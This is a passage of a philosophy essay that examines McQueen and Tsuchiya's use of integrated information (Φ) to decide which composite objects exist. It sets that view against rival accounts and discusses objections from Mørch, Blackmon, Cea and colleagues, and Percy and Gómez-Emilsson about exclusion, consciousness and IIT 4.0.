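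The fish in a lake have far more Φ than the lake, but they do not exclude it because they are not among its parts. McQueen and Tsuchiya raise two possibilities without settling the question. If no group of water molecules has more Φ than a single molecule, the molecules exist and the lake does not. If the lake as a whole has more Φ than any of its candidate parts, the lake exists. They add that the answer can change with the state of the water, so a lake could go in and out of existence without gaining or losing any water.

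**Classrooms.** Students in a well-taught class give one another feedback, so the class may have some Φ. McQueen and Tsuchiya estimate that each student's brain contains far more feedback, and conclude that the students exist and the class does not, which agrees with common sense.

McQueen and Tsuchiya consider it entirely unclear whether Φ is highest in a forest, its trees or the trees' cells. Most of the feedback in a forest seems to occur inside individual trees, which would make a forest like a classroom. But they cite research on underground fungal networks through which trees share water and nutrients and pass on signals about insects, disease and drought.

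Each starling in a flock matches the speed and direction of its roughly seven nearest neighbours. A neuron in a typical mammalian brain exchanges feedback with between 1,000 and 10,000 others. Assuming that bird brains are similar, McQueen and Tsuchiya conclude that each bird's brain has more Φ than the flock, so the birds exist and the flock does not.

Counting connections is a poor way to reach this conclusion. Each unit in Mayeux's ring takes input from only three units, but the ring has more integrated information than any of its parts. A densely connected network can have little integrated information if it has one weak place to cut. The conclusion is still plausible, because separating one bird from the flock would probably disrupt much less than cutting through the bird's brain.

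### Tables and chairs

The Φ-restriction conflicts most clearly with common sense over tables and chairs. McQueen and Tsuchiya find little feedback in a table at the scale of portions of wood, molecules or atoms, so they think a table is unlikely to be a maximum of Φ. Perhaps some of its molecules are, in which case the molecules exist and the table does not. Lewis predicted that a precise restriction would conflict with common sense in this way. McQueen and Tsuchiya give three reasons for not regarding the conflict as a refutation.

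First, McQueen and Tsuchiya say that our confidence that tables exist comes from everyday familiarity, which may tell us little about metaphysics. This is reasonable, but they use the same kind of intuition against other proposals, such as when they object to van Inwagen's view because it eliminates water molecules.

McQueen and Tsuchiya's second reason is the Eleatic principle, that to be is to have causal powers. IIT adds that a composite must have causal powers over itself. Tables seem to lack these, so they think the principle may override our intuition that tables exist. The name comes from Plato's *Sophist*, in which a speaker grants real existence to anything that can affect something else or be affected. Albantakis and colleagues note that IIT is stricter, since it requires both. A table seems to pass even this stricter test, because it holds up plates and moves when someone pushes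 it. Merricks would reply that the atoms do all of this, but McQueen and Tsuchiya do not rely on that argument here. The table fails only because IIT also requires it to have powers over itself, and the Eleatic principle does not support that requirement.

IIT makes a stronger claim about what exists than McQueen and Tsuchiya do. According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, the theory's assumptions imply that anything without a maximum of φ_s does not "truly exist", and exists at best from the perspective of some conscious being.

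Finally, McQueen and Tsuchiya can borrow a strategy from van Inwagen, who also denies that there are tables and chairs. "There is a chair in the room" is false if taken literally, but it is close to a true statement, that the room contains some things arranged chairwise. This explains why the sentence is correct to say in ordinary life. But nihilists can use the same kind of paraphrase, and for water molecules and lakes too. The better paraphrase works for tables, the less reason we have to restrict composition to save other familiar objects.

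### A rival answer from physics

The philosophers McKenzie and Muller (2016), in *Bound States and the Special Composition Question*, propose a restriction on composition that counts tables as objects. On their view, things compose an object if and only if they interact and are in a common bound state, which means that their total energy is negative and they have too little kinetic energy to escape their attraction to each other. An electron and a proton compose a hydrogen atom until the electron gains enough energy to break free. A rocket is part of a whole that includes the Earth until the rocket passes escape velocity.

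This rule allows for atoms, molecules, water droplets, toasters, mountains, planets and galaxies, and for wholes within wholes. The quarks in a proton are bound to one another, and the proton is bound to the electron, but the quarks are not directly bound to the electron. McKenzie and Muller therefore count something as a part of an object if a chain of bound states connects them, which makes the quarks parts of the atom.

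Like McQueen and Tsuchiya, McKenzie and Muller answer the argument from vagueness by accepting a sharp cut-off. McKenzie and Muller's cut-off is at zero energy, where physicists already had reason to draw a line. Any doubt about which side a system falls on comes from the limits of our instruments. Energy is also well defined for continuous quantities, so they do not need to divide a lake into units.

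Paul Teller objects that a jacket and trousers compose a suit although they are not bound to each other. The definition may also count too many things as objects. Two stones lying still on a shelf have no kinetic energy relative to each other, and their mutual gravity gives them a very slightly negative potential energy, so the rule, taken literally, implies that they compose an object. McQueen and Tsuchiya object to fastening on the grounds that gravity fastens everything to some degree. That objection partly applies here too, although things that move apart fast enough are not bound.

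McQueen and Tsuchiya do not discuss this proposal, but it seems to do at least as well as theirs on their two tests, since it gives definite answers for real physical systems and keeps most of the objects that people believe in. The advantage of the Φ-restriction is that its wholes must make a difference to themselves that their parts do not make separately. How much this matters depends on whether we agree with Merricks that a composite's existence depends on what it does.

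## Which systems would be single conscious subjects

McQueen and Tsuchiya leave open whether Φ has anything to do with consciousness, but they end by asking what would follow if it did. On the usual interpretation of IIT, every complex is conscious, and the more Φ it has, the more conscious it is. A part's φ helps determine what the complex's experience is like, but the part has no experience of its own, because exclusion allows only one subject there.

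McQueen and Tsuchiya deny that their view implies panpsychism, on which consciousness is everywhere in nature, because a group of neurons can exist, by having positive φ, without being conscious. They are right, but their view is still close to panpsychism. If every complex is conscious, then every composite that the Φ-restriction allows is either a conscious subject or part of one. A lake that exists as a complex would be conscious, and so would the pair of units that swap states.

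Existence and consciousness could each be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. McQueen and Tsuchiya consider their proposal compatible with all four combinations:

1. Both are all-or-nothing.
2. Existence is all-or-nothing and consciousness comes in degrees.
3. Existence comes in degrees and consciousness is all-or-nothing.
4. Both come in degrees.

McQueen and Tsuchiya treat existence as all-or-nothing. Consciousness could then still come in degrees, as IIT normally holds, or Φ could determine only whether something is conscious at all. If existence came in degrees, human brains would exist more than any other known composite, since they seem to have the most Φ. McQueen and Tsuchiya say it is unclear what existing more would mean, though philosophers who already believe in degrees of existence might find Φ a useful measure of them.

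McQueen and Tsuchiya treat existence as all-or-nothing, but IIT 4.0's principle of maximal existence seems to make sense only if candidates can exist to different degrees. Without degrees, they need some other reason for exclusion, a problem they do not mention.

### The internet and computers

McQueen and Tsuchiya think that people could in theory connect themselves through the internet into a system with more integrated information than a human brain. But users might not want this, because an internet that complex could be hard to control. If it happened, people would probably continue to exist, because each brain would have positive φ relative to the internet complex.

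McQueen and Tsuchiya do not say whether people would still be conscious if the internet's Φ exceeded that of their brains. By their rule about parts, people would not be conscious if the complex included their brains. Each brain would contribute to the experience of one enormous subject and have no experience itself. A complex made only of cables and machines would share no units with a brain and so could not exclude it. Users' preferences would offer little protection, because nobody can calculate Φ for the internet or would know that it was about to exceed that of a brain.

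IIT's proponents do not expect today's computers to be conscious in the way people are. In *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Tononi and Boly (2025) argue that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything, because consciousness depends on how a system is physically built, not on its intelligence. McQueen and Tsuchiya say that supercomputers may soon be able to simulate the brain's complexity, but according to IIT, the simulation would not give the computer a brain's integrated information.

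### McQueen's doubts about IIT

In *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory* (2019), written before the paper on composition, McQueen called IIT promising but raised several problems for it. IIT starts from axioms about experience that are meant to be self-evident. McQueen finds some of them unclear and others doubtful, and is not convinced that they lead to IIT's claims about physical systems.

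The best-known problem concerns grids of identical logic gates. According to IIT, a suitable two-dimensional grid of *N* exclusive-or gates has

Φ = √*N*.

If a human brain has a Φ of one billion, a grid of a billion billion gates would be as conscious as a person. Many people find this implausible. McQueen adds that the grid makes it even harder to explain why any physical process comes with experience. We can blame the difficulty in the brain's case on our ignorance of the details. But we already know everything relevant about the grid, and it still seems possible that the grid feels nothing.

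McQueen responds by combining IIT with illusionism, a view defended by the philosopher Keith Frankish. On this view, our experiences only seem to have felt qualities, because introspection misrepresents physical states of the brain. McQueen suggests that introspection misrepresents integrated information. A grid may have a lot of integrated information, but it cannot introspect, so there is nothing it is like to be a grid.

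These doubts make the later paper's neutrality easier to understand. In 2019, McQueen uses the same pair of swapping units and suggests that any theory on which the pair is conscious probably still lacks a sufficient condition for consciousness. It is much easier to believe that the pair, or the grid, is one object than that it is a mind.

In 2019 McQueen could accept that integrated information (Φ) sometimes has no unique value, because illusionism does not require it to be anything fundamental. This defence is not available for the Φ-restriction, which uses Φ as a criterion of existence.

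### Can a distant change make someone unconscious?

Exclusion implies that a system could lose consciousness because of a change elsewhere, even if nothing inside it changed. David Chalmers raised this objection briefly, and *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch 2019) develops it. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because someone taller can walk in. Having more integrated information than any overlapping system is like being the tallest, whereas consciousness seems to be like height. Removing the oxygen from a room makes people unconscious, but only by affecting their brains.

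Mørch imagines ten brains that form a grid with far less Φ than any one of them. As more brains join, the grid's Φ slowly rises until it exceeds that of each brain, perhaps when the trillionth joins. At that moment all the brains stop being conscious, including those so far away that the new connection has had no effect on them. Tononi pointed out to Mørch that noise in the connections would eventually stop the grid's Φ from rising. Mørch replies that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that a real grid's Φ could exceed that of conscious elements with less Φ than a brain.

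Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces a version of this problem, because three attractive claims cannot all be true: consciousness is intrinsic, conscious systems do not overlap, and consciousness is constituted by more fundamental properties. Merricks raised an earlier version of this conflict. Mørch suggests that IIT might do best to give up the third claim.

Blackmon (2021) argues in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* that this does not solve the problem and that IIT should allow conscious systems to overlap. Suppose three logic gates, A, B and C, form a conscious complex. We build an exact duplicate of the pair AB and use simple independent devices to send it the same signals that AB receives from its surroundings. The duplicate is conscious if nothing that overlaps it has more Φ, whereas AB is not conscious, even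 though the two pairs are physically identical and do the same things.

AB is then a philosophical zombie, an unconscious physical duplicate of something conscious. Blackmon argues that IIT makes it likely that simple zombies exist, whereas philosophers usually claim only that zombies are conceivable. IIT would also let people learn about distant parts of the universe by introspection. Anyone who knew that IIT was true and that they were conscious could infer that they were not part of anything with more Φ.

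The Φ-restriction partly avoids this result if we set consciousness aside. If AB has positive φ within the larger complex, both pairs exist. But if AB has zero φ there, its duplicate could be an object while AB is not. Whether two things compose a third would then depend on their surroundings, even if nothing about the two things or their behaviour differed.

Blackmon would drop exclusion and accept that each human brain contains an astronomical number of overlapping subjects. We cannot rule this out by introspection, because each subject would report being alone. The philosopher Luke Roelofs also defends the idea that minds can be made up of other minds, and holds that such composite minds are everywhere.

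Blackmon finds evidence that one conscious subject can contain another in the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere of the brain at a time before surgery. One patient recalled that, while the left hemisphere was asleep, they looked at an object and every word was on the tip of the tongue. The part of the brain that noticed this difficulty must have been awake. Blackmon argues that it had probably been conscious before the anaesthetic too, at the same time as the larger region that contained it.

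This evidence is weak, because the waking hemisphere could remember what the whole brain experienced without having been a subject itself. Blackmon objects that one subject would then remember what it was like to be another. That would be odd, but no odder than one head containing an astronomical number of subjects.

McQueen and Tsuchiya could not easily follow Blackmon in dropping exclusion. If every candidate with positive Φ existed, they would have to accept classrooms and flocks as objects.

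Defenders of IIT could also reply that AB does not exist while it is inside the larger complex, so there is no zombie. Fallon and Blackmon (2021) discuss this reply in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* and ask what existence would have to mean in IIT for it to work. If a thing must actually interact with other things to exist, then the universe does not exist, because there is nothing else for it to interact with. If the ability to interact is enough, then AB seems to exist after all. Fallon and Blackmon suggest that defenders of IIT might escape this problem by holding that the universe exists only derivatively, in a way that depends on conscious beings.

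McQueen and Tsuchiya cannot use this reply whenever AB has positive φ, because their second clause implies that it exists.

### IIT 4.0 on what exists

IIT's proponents deny that excluded things genuinely exist. Tononi and Boly draw a "great divide of being" between conscious entities, which exist for themselves, and things such as apples, tables and planets, which exist only for something else.

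McQueen and Tsuchiya allow for parts that exist in their own right without being conscious, a category this account seems to lack. The nearest equivalent is the contents of an experience, such as a face someone sees, which Tononi and Boly say genuinely exist as sub-structures within the experience. In IIT 4.0, groups with positive φ give an experience its structure. McQueen and Tsuchiya take a similar result in IIT 3.0 to show that the groups are material objects. The mathematics is compatible with both interpretations.

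Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, read IIT 4.0 literally as implying that unconscious bodies and rocks do not exist, much as chemists now say of phlogiston, the substance once thought to explain burning. Even a conscious network is just an experience described from outside in physical terms. But IIT is also meant to be a realist theory, on which something exists independently of our own experience. Cea and colleagues ask how it can be realist if only experiences exist.

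They reject the reply that realism is only a working assumption, since it would still be an assumption about what exists. They also reject the reply that tables exist only for observers, because realism about tables requires them to exist whether or not anyone observes them. They think the best solution is a version of IIT in which the world outside my experience consists of other experiences. This makes the theory consistent, but does little to address McQueen and Tsuchiya's question about when material objects form a whole.

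In *Only consciousness truly exists?*, Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024) argue that things that supposedly do not exist can determine what does. In their example, a unit A belongs to two overlapping pairs, AB and AC. At first AB has a φ_s of 0.32 and AC has 0.28, so AB exists, while AC and the single unit C do not. When they switch C on and connect it to itself, AC rises to 0.30 and AB falls to 0.29, so AB stops existing. They find it very strange that changing something non-existent could have this effect.

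Cea and colleagues say that AB stays the same throughout, but its φ_s falls from 0.32 to 0.29. If it had stayed at 0.32, AB would have had the highest score. The score probably falls because C affects A, and IIT calculates AB's score against the background of C's current state. The example therefore supports Mørch and Blackmon's point that the amount of integrated information in a system can depend on its surroundings. Dropping exclusion would not remove that dependence.

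Cea and colleagues also describe an engineer who wires three logic gates together on a circuit board. The finished system has a φ_s of 0.42 and is conscious, but the separate gates presumably had none. The engineer has made something that truly exists out of parts that did not. IIT could reply that a gate is really many tiny conscious entities, which do exist. Cea and colleagues answer that integrated information is undefined for the smallest of these, because they could not be divided into parts. This answer is doubtful, since Marshall and colleagues do calculate φ_s for a single unit that acts on itself.

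Both problems also affect the Φ-restriction as McQueen and Tsuchiya state it, because it does not allow for simples outside a complex. If they added van Inwagen's clause for simples, they could say that C existed all along and that the engineer rearranged simples that already existed. Proponents of IIT 4.0 cannot say this without giving up the claim that only conscious things exist.

### Cats, students and subjects that move

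Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, ask how IIT explains why we experience many pieces of information together. On their reading of IIT 4.0, units do not exist as separate things while they belong to a complex, so the information is experienced together because only the complex exists to have the experience.

They cite McQueen and Tsuchiya for the suggestion that IIT may be closer to common sense than other accounts of parts and wholes. It might imply that a cat really exists, and that "cat" is not just a convenient word for some atoms. But they add that IIT is "not quite this commonsensical". The region inside a cat's skin contains many complexes, and the largest is probably a network in its brain. That network may be a single thing, but the cat as a whole exists only in the mind of someone who thinks about it.

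This is a serious problem for one of McQueen and Tsuchiya's own examples, in which the students' brains, "and therefore, the students", exclude the classroom. A student's whole body overlaps the complex in the student's brain and presumably has less Φ, so exclusion rules out the body as well. The second clause does not help, because it restores only things inside a complex, and the body extends beyond it. Only a region of the student's brain and some of that region's parts exist. The same reasoning applies to the starlings. Van Inwagen's view at least allows whole organisms to exist.

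Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also give a reason to doubt that parts can still exist inside a complex. If the units exist and affect one another as usual, their interactions explain everything the complex does, so the complex seems to have no causal role of its own. This resembles Merricks's argument about the baseball. A whole can have positive Φ even if its parts, acting together, cause everything it causes. So McQueen and Tsuchiya can hold that the parts still exist, but they have not shown that wholes are irreducible in Merricks's sense.

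Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out that the group with the highest φ_s can change as different neurons fire, even if all the connections stay the same. If the new main complex overlaps or adjoins the old one, we can say that the subject has grown, shrunk or moved. But the new complex might lie in a separate region, with other units in between. Then either the original subject stays where it was while a larger one appears elsewhere in the same brain, or the subject jumps to the new region without crossing the space between. In the first case, the person who answers a researcher's questions may not be the brain's main complex, and researchers could no longer test IIT simply by looking for the region with the most integrated information.

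McQueen and Tsuchiya offer several possible solutions. A proponent of IIT could hold that no subject lasts longer than a moment, or that an apparent jump consists of many smaller steps, each to a neighbouring region. If successive main complexes in a healthy brain always overlap, the problem would never arise for people, but nobody has yet established whether they always overlap.

If a person is a complex, a person could go in and out of existence as brain activity shifts, as McQueen and Tsuchiya allow that a lake could. Their rule determines which wholes exist at a given moment, but not whether a whole at one moment is the same as a whole at the next. Van Inwagen can answer that question by appealing to a single continuing life, but feedback provides no obvious substitute.
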